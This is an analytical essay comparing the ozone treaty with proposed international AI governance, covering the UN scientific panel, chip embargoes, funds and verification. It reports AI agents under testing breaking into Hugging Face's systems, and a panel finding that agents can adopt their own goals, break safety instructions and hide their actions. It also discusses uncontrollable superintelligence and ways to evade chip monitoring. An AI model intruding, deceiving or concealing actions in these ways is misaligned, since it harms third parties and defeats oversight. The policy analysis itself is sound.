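The UN General Assembly set up the UN panel through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. The panel has 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, none can work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and write one summary report a year plus any shorter briefs they think necessary. The reports are to be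 "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel does not cover military AI, which is one of the main reasons governments give for racing.

Member states disagreed about how closely governments should be tied to the panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose governing link and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would approve each report and could rewrite passages by a two-thirds vote. The final resolution has no such council, which protects the scientists from political editing but also means that no government has to endorse their reports.

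In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, voted against, along with Paraguay.

The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio was also one of Ho's co-authors in 2023. The panel has published three main documents so far:

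- **1 July 2026:** the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do.
- **21 September 2026:** a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
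- **November 2026:** a brief on what countries need in order to benefit from AI. It concludes that they do not all have to build frontier models, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

The September brief is the panel's most specific work on safety. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that the companies had neglected basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control. It published the brief within months of the incident, much faster than a four-year assessment, though Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than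 the annual reports.

The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The chairs of the second dialogue will consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These consultations are the closest the process comes to a negotiation, though they are still far from one. The chairs will pass the common understandings to a wider UN review of digital policy, at which the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

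The *International AI Safety Report* is older and has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. Thirty countries commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio led the 96 experts who published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris. They issued a shorter update in October 2025 because AI had advanced so much since the first edition, and a second full edition followed in February 2026.

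Neither body is part of a treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not rely on either of them, and no government has to change a law or limit because of their findings.

### The case for agreeing on the facts first

People who call for a panel without also calling for limits on AI think governments have to agree on the facts before they can agree on rules. A limit on AI would require some countries to give up a great deal, and they are unlikely to accept it on the word of a rival government or a company that sells AI. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite for any global commitment" on protecting people from AI. In a proposal reproduced in Kaspersen and Wallach's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), Geoff Mulgan and colleagues made a similar case for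 a Global AI Observatory. They wanted governments to agree on the facts immediately, as a condition for more serious regulation later.

Governments can also set up a panel now. It costs little, it does not require the United States and China to trust each other's inspectors, and it gives the many countries without a leading AI company advice that no such company controls. If governments later decide to negotiate, they will already have a common set of terms and experts who know one another.

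Some supporters prefer to keep a panel separate from regulation. United Nations University (2025) concluded from the history of such bodies that this separation protects scientists' credibility. If a finding automatically triggered a limit, governments would have a strong reason to fill the panel with allies. The ozone treaty deals with this by leaving the decision to the parties, so its scientists can inform the law without making it. The argument is therefore a good reason not to give scientists a vote on the limits, but a weaker reason to have no limits.

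AI may advance too quickly for policymakers to wait for agreement on the facts. The UN panel itself warned in July that policymakers need evidence, but that once the evidence is clear "it may be too late to act on it".

### Disagreement and company secrets

Experts may also fail to agree, and a panel set up too early might only draw more attention to their disagreement. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that experts differed even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that there was little research for a commission to assess. By comparison, the IPCC's scientists had 14,000 papers to draw on for one recent report. LawAI cites the researcher Huw Roberts's objection that almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC, so AI may be too young a subject for a similar body.

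This has become less true of some questions. Forty experts from every region have now endorsed the finding that current training can produce agents that deceive people. But that finding is about behaviour people have already observed. Disagreement is greatest over extreme risks, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI research conference organise the search for consensus. Those risks also matter most to people who want a halt. Morse and colleagues want the experts' report to include every credible position. That would be honest, but a government that did not want limits could always pick the position that suited it.

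The other objection is that companies hold much of the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) points out that a panel that relies on peer-reviewed research will miss the newest information, because the leading companies keep it to themselves. UNRIC's *AI explained* notes that companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) expected strong commercial and political pressure on developers to play down the risks of their systems.

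Ozone scientists had an advantage because they could study the atmosphere without companies' cooperation. The British team found the ozone loss with its own instruments, and NASA then confirmed it from satellite readings. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), those readings had sat in an archive for years because software had marked them as errors. Companies knew the most about substitutes for CFCs, so the treaty's technology panel recruited their engineers. Many of those engineers worked for businesses that used CFCs and needed a replacement, which gave them a reason to share what they learned. An AI company has much less reason to tell a panel that its best product is dangerous.

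Proposals differ on how a panel should get its evidence. Morse and colleagues would keep people with current industry ties off the main expert committee, allow up to three in each working group, and consult companies through a separate council. Mulgan and colleagues wanted an international database of AI incidents, a register of the most important systems with rules on access to them, and protection or rewards for whistleblowers. The UN panel has some members from industry but no right to demand data, since its job is to assess existing research. A treaty could require companies to hand over test results, so a panel without one is more limited in what it can find out.

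### What scientists knew in September 1987

In the ozone treaty, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole. This is an argument against waiting for the science to be settled before acting.

The dates support this, though some accounts confuse them. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* puts the treaty two months before the discovery of the hole. In fact the discovery came first:

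- **May 1985:** the British team publishes its report of the ozone hole.
- **August to October 1986:** Solomon leads an American expedition to Antarctica, which finds signs that chlorine is responsible. Other scientists still think that air movements or the solar cycle could explain the loss.
- **August and September 1987:** NASA flies research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile.
- **16 September 1987:** governments adopt the Montreal Protocol. On the same day, one of the aircraft records ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the ozone-destroying reactions, rises.
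- **March 1988:** an international review led by NASA concludes that chlorine from human sources is mainly to blame for the hole.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators finished before the best evidence arrived, and they had largely left the ozone hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet explain it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists a clear scientific consensus among the conditions for the treaty's success, which describes the later cuts more accurately than the first ones.

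But the negotiators could draw on 13 years of research into the effect of chlorine on ozone, and on a large international assessment published in 1986, to which about 150 scientists had contributed. Most scientists agreed on the mechanism and accepted that continued growth in CFCs would eventually thin the ozone layer, although they disagreed about how much and how soon, and their estimates of the amount had changed several times. Researchers who worry about superintelligence have also proposed a mechanism, and the behaviour of AI agents in 2026 gives it some support, but there is far less agreement that it would lead to catastrophe.

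The amount of scientific agreement a treaty needs also depends on how much it requires of governments. They agreed to halve CFC production and consumption before scientists had explained the ozone hole, wrote into the preamble that they would pursue elimination "on the basis of developments in scientific knowledge", and committed to a full phase-out only after the cause was clear. This is a good precedent for modest limits on AI while experts still disagree, but a weaker one for campaigners who want a complete halt at the start.

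## Calls to copy the trade penalties and the fund for poorer countries

Any limit on AI, even a modest one, gives each government a reason to stay out, because its companies could carry on while everyone else's held back. The ozone treaty countered this with trade bans against countries outside it and, from 1990, with money for developing countries that joined. *Lessons from Ozone* credits these incentives with much of the treaty's success, which many other environmental agreements have not matched. A few writers want similar incentives for AI. Josephine Schwab takes the idea from the ozone treaty, while the more detailed plans are based on nuclear treaties.

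### Making an agreement costly to leave

Schwab has worked on climate governance and now leads a research team on AI policy. Schwab's article *What AI governance can learn from climate* argues that people in AI policy have ignored three decades of experience with a slow global danger. It mostly describes the problem. When a reader who works on climate asked how people in AI could use the article, Schwab made three suggestions. One was to run campaigns through parliaments and other existing channels, where climate groups have spent decades building trust. The other two draw on the ozone treaty.

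Schwab wants governments to make capability thresholds legal conditions for deployment. A law might, for example, bar a company from releasing a model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking skill until the company has added safeguards. METR, a non-profit, already tests some advanced models before release, and Schwab would build on that work.

A rule about deployment doesn't cover models that a company has not yet released, such as the OpenAI agents that were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The Montreal Protocol restricted production as well as use, so a closer copy would also restrict training, as the MIRI draft does.

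Schwab also gives two different accounts of why the ozone treaty worked. In the reply, Schwab credits measurable indicators from scientists, but in a related essay, *Governing the unprecedented*, Schwab praises the treaty as precaution "under profound uncertainty". Precaution describes the 1987 cuts better, since governments agreed on them before scientists had explained the ozone hole. That precedent suggests that governments could set the first thresholds for AI before the tests are very good.

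The remaining suggestion is to penalize countries that leave an AI agreement. Schwab thinks the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave without penalty, while the ozone treaty had trade measures against states that did not sign. For AI, Schwab suggests conditions on market access or links to legal liability, but does not work out either. Members might bar companies based in non-member countries from selling AI services in their markets, or hold those companies automatically liable for any harm their systems cause.

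Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that the Paris Agreement has over 190 parties. Countries can leave it without penalty, which may have helped to attract them. Each member sets its own target, so joining demands little. Penalties for leaving matter more when a treaty requires something that a government would rather not do. Palacio wants a Paris Agreement for AI that includes mandatory incident reports, protection of model weights and independent tests of dangerous systems. Some governments would have more reason to leave as they accepted more of these duties.

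A trade penalty also needs a product that customs officers can stop at a port, such as a cylinder of CFC-12. The Paris negotiators had no comparable product to ban because making nearly anything emits some carbon dioxide. AI models are hard to stop at a port because they cross borders as data, but the chips that train and run them are physical goods from a small number of factories, so the detailed plans restrict trade in chips.

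### How a trade ban can make membership grow

Non-party trade measures can make joining a treaty self-reinforcing:

1. Members stop trading the controlled product with non-members.
2. While there are few members, an outsider hardly notices, because it can trade with all the other outsiders.
3. Each country that joins takes its trade with it, so the market outside shrinks and the market inside grows.
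4. The cost of obeying the treaty stays roughly the same while the cost of staying out rises. At some point staying out becomes the more expensive choice.
5. After that, every new member makes it easier for the next country to decide, and a member that left would lose its trade with all the others.

An invented example shows where the choice changes. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each gains 2 from every other state it trades the product with. Obeying the treaty costs a member 8. Members and outsiders do not trade with each other.

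If *k* of the other nine states have joined, a state that joins them gets 2*k* − 8. If it stays out, it gets 2(9 − *k*), or 18 − 2*k*. Joining is better when 4*k* is more than 26, which requires at least seven of the other states to have joined.

| Other states that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 18 | Stay out |
| 3 | −2 | 12 | Stay out |
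| 6 | 4 | 6 | Stay out |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | Join |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | Join |

Without the trade ban, every state could trade with all nine others. A member would get 18 − 8 = 10 and an outsider would get 18, so no state would join for the sake of trade.

The ban hurts early members as well as outsiders, because early members lose most of their customers. States would therefore leave a group of fewer than eight, while a group of eight or more would grow to include everyone. The treaty could avoid this problem by taking effect only after eight states have ratified it. A state could then ratify early without risk, because the ban would not apply until there were enough members. The ozone treaty could not take effect until its parties accounted for two thirds of world consumption, which gave early ratifiers similar protection.

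A fund would only slightly lower the number of members needed before another country would join. If it paid half the cost of complying, that number would fall from seven to six. If it paid the whole cost, the number would fall only to five, because a new member would still lose its trade with non-members. A fund and a trade ban work better together than either does alone.

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) calls the threat of trade restrictions a significant incentive, and cites one count of only 15 manufacturers when concern about the ozone hole began. But it also describes the promise of money and technology as critical in getting more states to sign, and says the fund helped attract China. It is hard to tell how much each incentive contributed, because governments faced both at once.

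The example doesn't count any harm the treaty prevents. When all ten states are members, each gets 10 from trade instead of 18, so the treaty is worth having only if it prevents more than 8 in harm to each of them. A trade ban could hold a treaty together equally well whether or not the treaty was worth having.

It also assumes that members obey. *The AI regulator's dilemma* models a developer that can join a scheme and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Members get the same benefits from joining whether they follow the rules or secretly break them, so those benefits don't affect the choice between the two. Chip access may therefore persuade a government to join without persuading it to follow the rules. To make members comply, inspectors have to catch cheats much more often than they wrongly accuse honest members, and those caught have to lose something valuable,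 such as the chips.

### Denying AI chips to outsiders

The market for AI chips is much more concentrated than the one in the example. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that factories need to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory used with the processors.

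If such a supplier joins, that alone can change another state's choice. Suppose a state's trade with the supplier is worth 14 and its trade with each of the other eight states is worth 0.5. If only the supplier has joined, the state gets 14 − 8 = 6 by joining too, and 8 × 0.5 = 4 by staying out. Which countries join therefore matters much more than how many do. The supplier has the hardest decision, because at first it would give up all its customers.

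In the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body would have to authorise and track every transfer of AI chips or the equipment to make them:

- Sales of chips between members would have a presumption of approval.
- Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would have no such presumption. The executive council would have to agree unanimously, after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty.
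- Sales of either to non-members would have a presumption of denial.

The drafters are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory keeps producing them. A country might otherwise join, build its own chip industry and leave. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries through the cloud, under supervision, but the drafters say members could ban this too if necessary.

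Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason for countries to join. For the embargo, they cite the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, Cold War controls on exports to the Communist bloc, and current American rules on chips. They do not mention the ozone treaty's ban on trading CFCs with non-members, although it is a direct precedent for using trade in a commercial product to build membership.

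They would also penalise leaving far more heavily than Schwab suggests. Besides losing its large chip clusters, a departing country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment. Other options they mention are switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They admit that ordinary penalties may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

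In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a milder measure, the Secure Chips Agreement. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards for training the most advanced models and check that governments enforced them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that passed this check.

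Belfield would introduce the scheme in four phases. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then hold each owner responsible for missing chips, with random audits. Later chips would have built-in security, such as a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal. Members would refuse to sell to countries outside the scheme only in the last phase.

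Members could renew the embargo's pressure with each generation of chips, because newer chips soon make stockpiles obsolete. The embargo would not affect most trade, since it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips. Belfield expects members to support it because they would not want a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money.

Belfield's test is whether a country meets the standards, and a country that failed could try again. The embargo could therefore encourage better rules even in a country that refused to sign anything. The test resembles the ozone treaty's exception for non-members that obey the limits, though Belfield does not draw the comparison.

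### The embargo that already exists

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to hold back China, and several allies have joined in. The most serious objection to using chip access to build a global agreement is that the main powers are already on opposite sides of an embargo.

A threat to withhold chips works better on a country that can buy them now than on one that has already lost access and begun to replace them. In the lopsided example, a second supplier outside the treaty could offer the state the same 14 units, and the state would then have no reason to join. China could become that supplier. In 2024 Belfield thought that China was years if not decades from independence in chips and that smuggling was minor. A year later Scher and colleagues wrote that China's chip industry was already making some notable AI chips, and they estimated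 that smuggling was substantial.

Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely than one that includes it. China objects to the export controls, the allies worry about Chinese espionage, and relations are generally poor. But Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile than the current rules, because it would give China a way to regain access. This is an improvement in principle, but it depends on the United States being willing to sell advanced chips to China if China passed the inspections, even though the controls are meant to keep China behind.

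The MIRI draft depends on the same concession. China would be a founding member, so sales of American chips to China would be approved by default, although the United States could still veto sales of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues think that fear of superintelligence, rather than chips, will have to bring the two countries together, and that the two could then use the embargo to bring in everyone else.

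The ozone treaty also developed roughly this way. The United States and the European Community, the main producers, negotiated their differences, and the trade measures then put pressure on countries outside the treaty. No government had been withholding CFCs from a rival beforehand, and from the start any outside country could avoid the trade ban by joining. With AI, the embargo came before any treaty, and a country cannot end it by accepting common limits.

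The United States could still use the controls in a negotiation by offering to relax them in return for limits and inspections. That offer loses value as China makes better chips. It would also be a bargain between two governments, whereas the ozone measures encouraged more countries to join over time.

Belfield expects smaller countries that buy many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to object if they lose access, and notes that critics could call the scheme as unfair as the division between states with and without nuclear weapons. The ozone treaty offered poorer countries money, and Scher explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power in return.

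### What an AI fund would pay for

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, lists help for poorer countries among the reasons the ozone treaty succeeded. Of the conditions it lists, this is the easiest for negotiators to copy, because they can set up a fund but cannot create scientific agreement or a substitute by voting.

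No one seems to have proposed an AI version of the Multilateral Fund in detail. The closest idea in the MIRI draft is a brief reference to "pooled resource mechanisms", which would let countries benefit from AI without paying for their own programmes. The draft's regular budget would come from the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, but would cover only the cost of running the treaty.

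The ozone fund had received $5 billion in contributions by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. It pays only the extra cost of obeying the treaty. Under limits like MIRI's, the same rule might cover:

- moving small groups of chips into monitored data centres
- running the national agency that would track restricted research
- finding other work for AI researchers whose field governments had closed

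The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for employing AI researchers, who might otherwise continue their work in secret.

Most of this money would go to countries that already have data centres and researchers. A poor country with no large chip clusters has little to convert. It would be giving up the chance to build advanced AI later, which cannot be priced the way a new production line can. Developing countries had a similar worry about refrigeration in 1987, but the Montreal fund could pay for a different coolant.

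For AI, the nearest equivalent is access to systems that already exist. A fund could buy computing time, train local staff, or pay for narrow medical and farming systems in languages that companies neglect. The UN panel's finding that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models supports this approach. But such spending has no natural limit, so donors and recipients would probably argue about it even more than the parties to the Montreal Protocol do.

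Anyone copying the ozone fund would also have to decide who controls the money. A committee of 14 runs the ozone fund, with seven members from developing countries and seven from the others. Decisions need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone. The MIRI draft would leave all the main decisions to two governments. Poorer countries might accept that for inspections, but would have less reason to accept it for a fund meant to win their consent.

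It is also unclear which countries a similar fund for AI would persuade to join. The ozone fund was valuable because China and India could have cancelled out other countries' cuts as they grew richer. The United States and China are the countries most able to break a limit on AI today, and neither needs a grant. The Gulf states can pay for their own chips.

That could change if training methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which 16 H100s could perform in about three days. Many countries could then train one, so richer governments would have good reason to bring them into an agreement before that happens.

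The Montreal Protocol protects developing countries that miss a target because funding fell short. That protection would be very hard to copy for AI. A late grant for a refrigerator factory leads to some extra tonnes of CFCs, but governments that feared a catastrophe from a single training run could not accept a late grant as a reason to let a country go ahead with one.

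## The case that the comparison is superficial

Critics of the comparison think ozone depletion was an easier problem to solve, whatever the treaty's trade bans and fund contributed. Their strongest argument is that governments in 1987 had to restrict a short list of chemicals, which a few firms made for a fairly small market. No country's military power depended on those chemicals, and the United States, the largest user, stood to gain from cutting them even if nobody else did. AI differs on all or most of these points, so a faithful copy of the Montreal Protocol could still fail. They also argue that AI has no ready substitute and is advancing faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

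### Objections that began with climate change

Most of these objections predate the debate about AI and were first raised against the idea that governments could solve climate change the way they had solved ozone loss. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and attributed their different fates mainly to the costs and benefits each would bring the United States. In the subtitle of *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) called the supposed path from one problem to the other "implausible".

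In *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, the political scientist Charles Parker and the atmospheric scientist Paul Young argued that ozone was an easier problem than climate change because it involved a specific set of chemicals and a limited number of companies, so fewer players could block a deal. They still thought climate negotiators could learn from how the protocol's parties kept tightening their targets without losing members' support.

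Several people have since applied parts of this argument to AI. The commenter under Dlal's post took up the points about few producers and easy substitution. Grey and Segerie (2025) added in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI has more immediate competitive stakes. Scher, who was arguing for a halt, raised the size of the market as a concession. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) makes the fullest argument about strategic value, but compares AI with weapons treaties rather than ozone.

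Sunstein's argument about American self-interest may be the most damaging to the comparison, but no writer on AI seems to have applied it in full.

### Defining what to limit

Each chemical listed in the 1987 treaty has a formula, so two laboratories testing the same cylinder should agree on what it contains. AI can't be identified by a formula, and the same system can do both useful and dangerous work.

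*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the nuclear comparison on the grounds that a nuclear treaty restricts a weapon, while an AI treaty would restrict something people use for coding, drug discovery and mathematics. According to the post, enforcement would become more painful as AI spreads through the economy.

Like AI, CFCs had many uses, but governments could regulate each use separately. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigerators. Sunstein reports that the ban cut American aerosol production by nearly 95 per cent at little cost. A government can't regulate a general-purpose AI model this way, because the skill that lets the model repair software also lets it find ways to break in.

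The usual reply is to limit the hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that inspectors who used chips to check large training runs would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. That conclusion depends on some preparation, above all a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. The paper also acknowledges that chip checks cannot address every important risk, and that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips.

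Chips are easy to define, but it is harder to establish what they are doing, since the same ones can train a new model or run an old one. Scher described three ways to tell the difference:

- **Reports from the chips themselves.** Each chip would record its own work. Current chips are not secure enough for this, because a government that owned them could tamper with the record.
- **Slow connections.** Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 64 and limit the traffic between groups. In a large training run, the groups have to exchange updates to the model after every step, so slow links would make the run very inefficient. Answering users' questions needs little traffic between groups and could carry on. Better methods of training across separate sites might defeat this.
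- **Repeating part of the work.** The owner would hand over a record of what the chips did, and inspectors would rerun a small piece elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

Scher calls all of this early-stage research. The ozone negotiators needed nothing like it, although even they left a gap by exempting chemicals used as feedstock. The objection is therefore sound, but narrower than critics make it. Governments can already define an AI chip and specify a number of operations, but they lack a reliable way to confirm how many were run when the chips' owner wants to hide it.

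### Scher's figures for the two markets

In the August 2025 talk, Scher put the CFC market around 1987 at roughly $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion. Scher estimated that the AI industry was about one and a half orders of magnitude larger than the CFC market, but warned that the range of error was wide.

$4 trillion is 400 times $10 billion, which is 2.6 orders of magnitude. One and a half orders of magnitude would be a factor of about 32. The two figures also measure different things. The size of a market is what customers spend in a year, while a company's stock market value is what investors would pay today for its expected future profits.

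A fairer comparison uses annual sales for both. Nvidia reported sales of about $216 billion for the year that ended in January 2026, mostly from data centre chips. That is about 22 times Scher's figure of $10 billion for CFCs. American consumer prices have nearly tripled since 1987, so $10 billion then is about $29 billion now, which lowers the ratio to about seven. The world economy also grew, from about $17 trillion in 1987 to about $117 trillion in 2025. As a share of the world economy, Nvidia's sales are about three times as large as the CFC market was.

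| What is compared | CFCs | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher's two figures | $10 billion in sales | $4 trillion in stock market value | 400 |
| Annual sales, in the money of the time | $10 billion | $216 billion | 22 |
| Annual sales, in today's money | $29 billion | $216 billion | 7 |
| Annual sales as a share of world output | 0.06 per cent | 0.18 per cent | 3 |

Scher's "one and a half orders" is therefore much closer to the ratio of sales than to the ratio of the two figures in the talk. The $10 billion is a rough number, so the real ratios could be a few times higher or lower. Nvidia is also only one company, and the firms that build and sell AI models have large sales of their own. But they spend much of that money on chips, so adding their sales to Nvidia's would count some of it twice.

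The $4 trillion valuation still matters politically, because a halt would mostly remove future profits, and the valuation is a better guide to those than last year's sales. Shareholders, pension funds and governments that expect tax revenue would resist losing those profits. The CFC makers had less at stake because they were large chemical companies with many other products. Sunstein thinks the low profits on CFCs were one likely reason American producers gave way.

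Market size also means little until it is weighed against the harm. A government would give up an industry seven times as large, or even 400 times, if it expected AI to cause a catastrophe, but would hesitate to give up a much smaller one if it did not.

### A few firms, then and now

Few plants made CFCs, and even fewer may make AI chips. By Scher's speculative estimate, about three factories in the world make all the logic dies, the part of an AI chip that does the calculating. If so, inspectors at those factories could in principle count every new chip.

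AI developers are few as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives "more diverse actors" as a reason AI is harder to govern than the climate, but elsewhere describes an oligopoly in which five companies control the large models that others build on. Both descriptions can be true, because a handful of companies train the most advanced models, while thousands adapt them and millions of people use them. A treaty would have to cover all of these groups if it regulated use, but only the first if it regulated training.

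Chip factories are also a less direct target than CFC plants. Closing a CFC plant reduced production of the harmful chemical itself, whereas chips already sold could go on training models for years after the chip factories closed. Scher expects inspectors to find large sites that use these chips easily, because one H100 uses about as much power as an average home and a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. Scher is unsure whether inspectors could find small sites.

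Having few firms does not always help negotiators. Sunstein describes how the company Imperial Chemical Industries strongly influenced the British government, which led public opposition to controls in the mid-1980s. The small number of producers made agreement manageable only after the main ones stopped fighting it. DuPont, the largest, began to support an international freeze in 1986, and Imperial Chemical Industries changed its position later. Nvidia and the leading AI developers are at least as influential in Washington as DuPont was, so a small number of firms could as easily stop a treaty as speed it up.

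The critics are wrong on the narrow question of how many factories inspectors would have to watch, because AI chipmaking is more concentrated than CFC production was.

### Military and political power

Many governments think their place in the world depends on AI, but none thought that about CFCs and halons, even though these chemicals had military uses, as Sunstein mentions.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a 2026 article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, criticizes the most careful version of a pause, a slowdown that applies only to the most capable systems, starts at agreed risk thresholds, and relies on checks among the few who can build them. The article accepts that the fear behind this proposal is legitimate, but objects that governments would have to restrain a technology they increasingly link to their survival, influence and military advantage.

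Dasdan goes further and argues that AI would be harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because military and economic pressures push governments in the same direction. Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the two sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats elsewhere discussed rules for new weapons. This is good evidence about countries at war but weaker evidence about rivals at peace, who have more to lose from an arms race and more time to talk.

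Government conduct in 2026 mostly supports the objection. In February the United States opposed even the UN's advisory panel on AI. That month the US Defense Department also demanded to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A government that pressures one of its own leading developers this hard evidently thinks the technology matters for defence. At the ozone talks that year, by contrast, the United States and China argued over the size of a fund and then settled.

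However, American officials seem to weigh AI's strategic value against trade, which leaves some room for a bargain. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department eased its rules so that it could approve, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the H100. If officials were certain that AI would decide the next war, they would be unlikely to let their main rival buy better chips.

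Scher replies that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its owner too. If governments believed this, each would want to hold back as long as the others did.

They would not have to be certain. Suppose a government values the lead it would gain from building superintelligence first at *A*, values the loss if the system escapes control at *L*, and puts the chance of that at *p*. If everyone else is holding back, building it is worth

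(1 − *p*)*A* − *pL*

This is more than zero only when *p* is below *A*/(*A* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times as bad as the lead is good, the government should hold back once *p* is above 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the government should hold back once *p* is above 1 per cent.

The reply therefore depends on what officials believe about *p*, and experts give them little help because the published estimates of an AI catastrophe that Grey and Segerie list run from zero to 99.9 per cent. It also depends on rivals holding back. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway would not avoid the danger by stopping, so it might as well try to build it first and hope to do so more safely. Finally, the reply covers only AI that nobody can control. Systems that analyse intelligence, guide drones or break into networks can be very useful to an army well before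 AI reaches that point, and the same large training runs may produce both kinds of AI.

### What the United States gained by acting alone

Sunstein's main argument is about costs and benefits. Its key figures are US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates taken from *Environment and Statecraft*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett. They compare the Montreal Protocol with a case in which the United States made the same cuts alone.

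| In billions of 1985 dollars | Montreal Protocol | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

By these estimates, each dollar the United States spent would have returned about $65 if it acted alone and $170 under the treaty. Most of the benefit came from better health. The EPA projected that, without controls, there would be more than five million American deaths from skin cancer and more than 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. Halving CFC use would cut the deaths to about 200,000 and the cataract cases to about two million.

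The United States still needed other countries in the long run, because their share of the problem was growing:

| Projected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7 per cent | 50 per cent |
| United States acts alone | 10.4 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

Acting alone would have bought Americans some decades of better protection, and that was enough to justify the cost.

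Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all cooperated. To test this, one also needs to know what the United States would have gained by doing nothing while everyone else made the cuts. Sunstein gives no figure for that. If the benefits of American and foreign cuts simply add up, it would be 3,575 − 1,373, or $2,202 billion:

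| Net benefit to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars | Others do nothing | Others make the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| United States does nothing | 0 | 2,202 |
| United States makes the cuts | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The United States, the treaty's most important member, is better off by $1,352 billion in both columns if it makes the cuts. It therefore had no reason to cheat, and nobody had to persuade it to act against its own interest.

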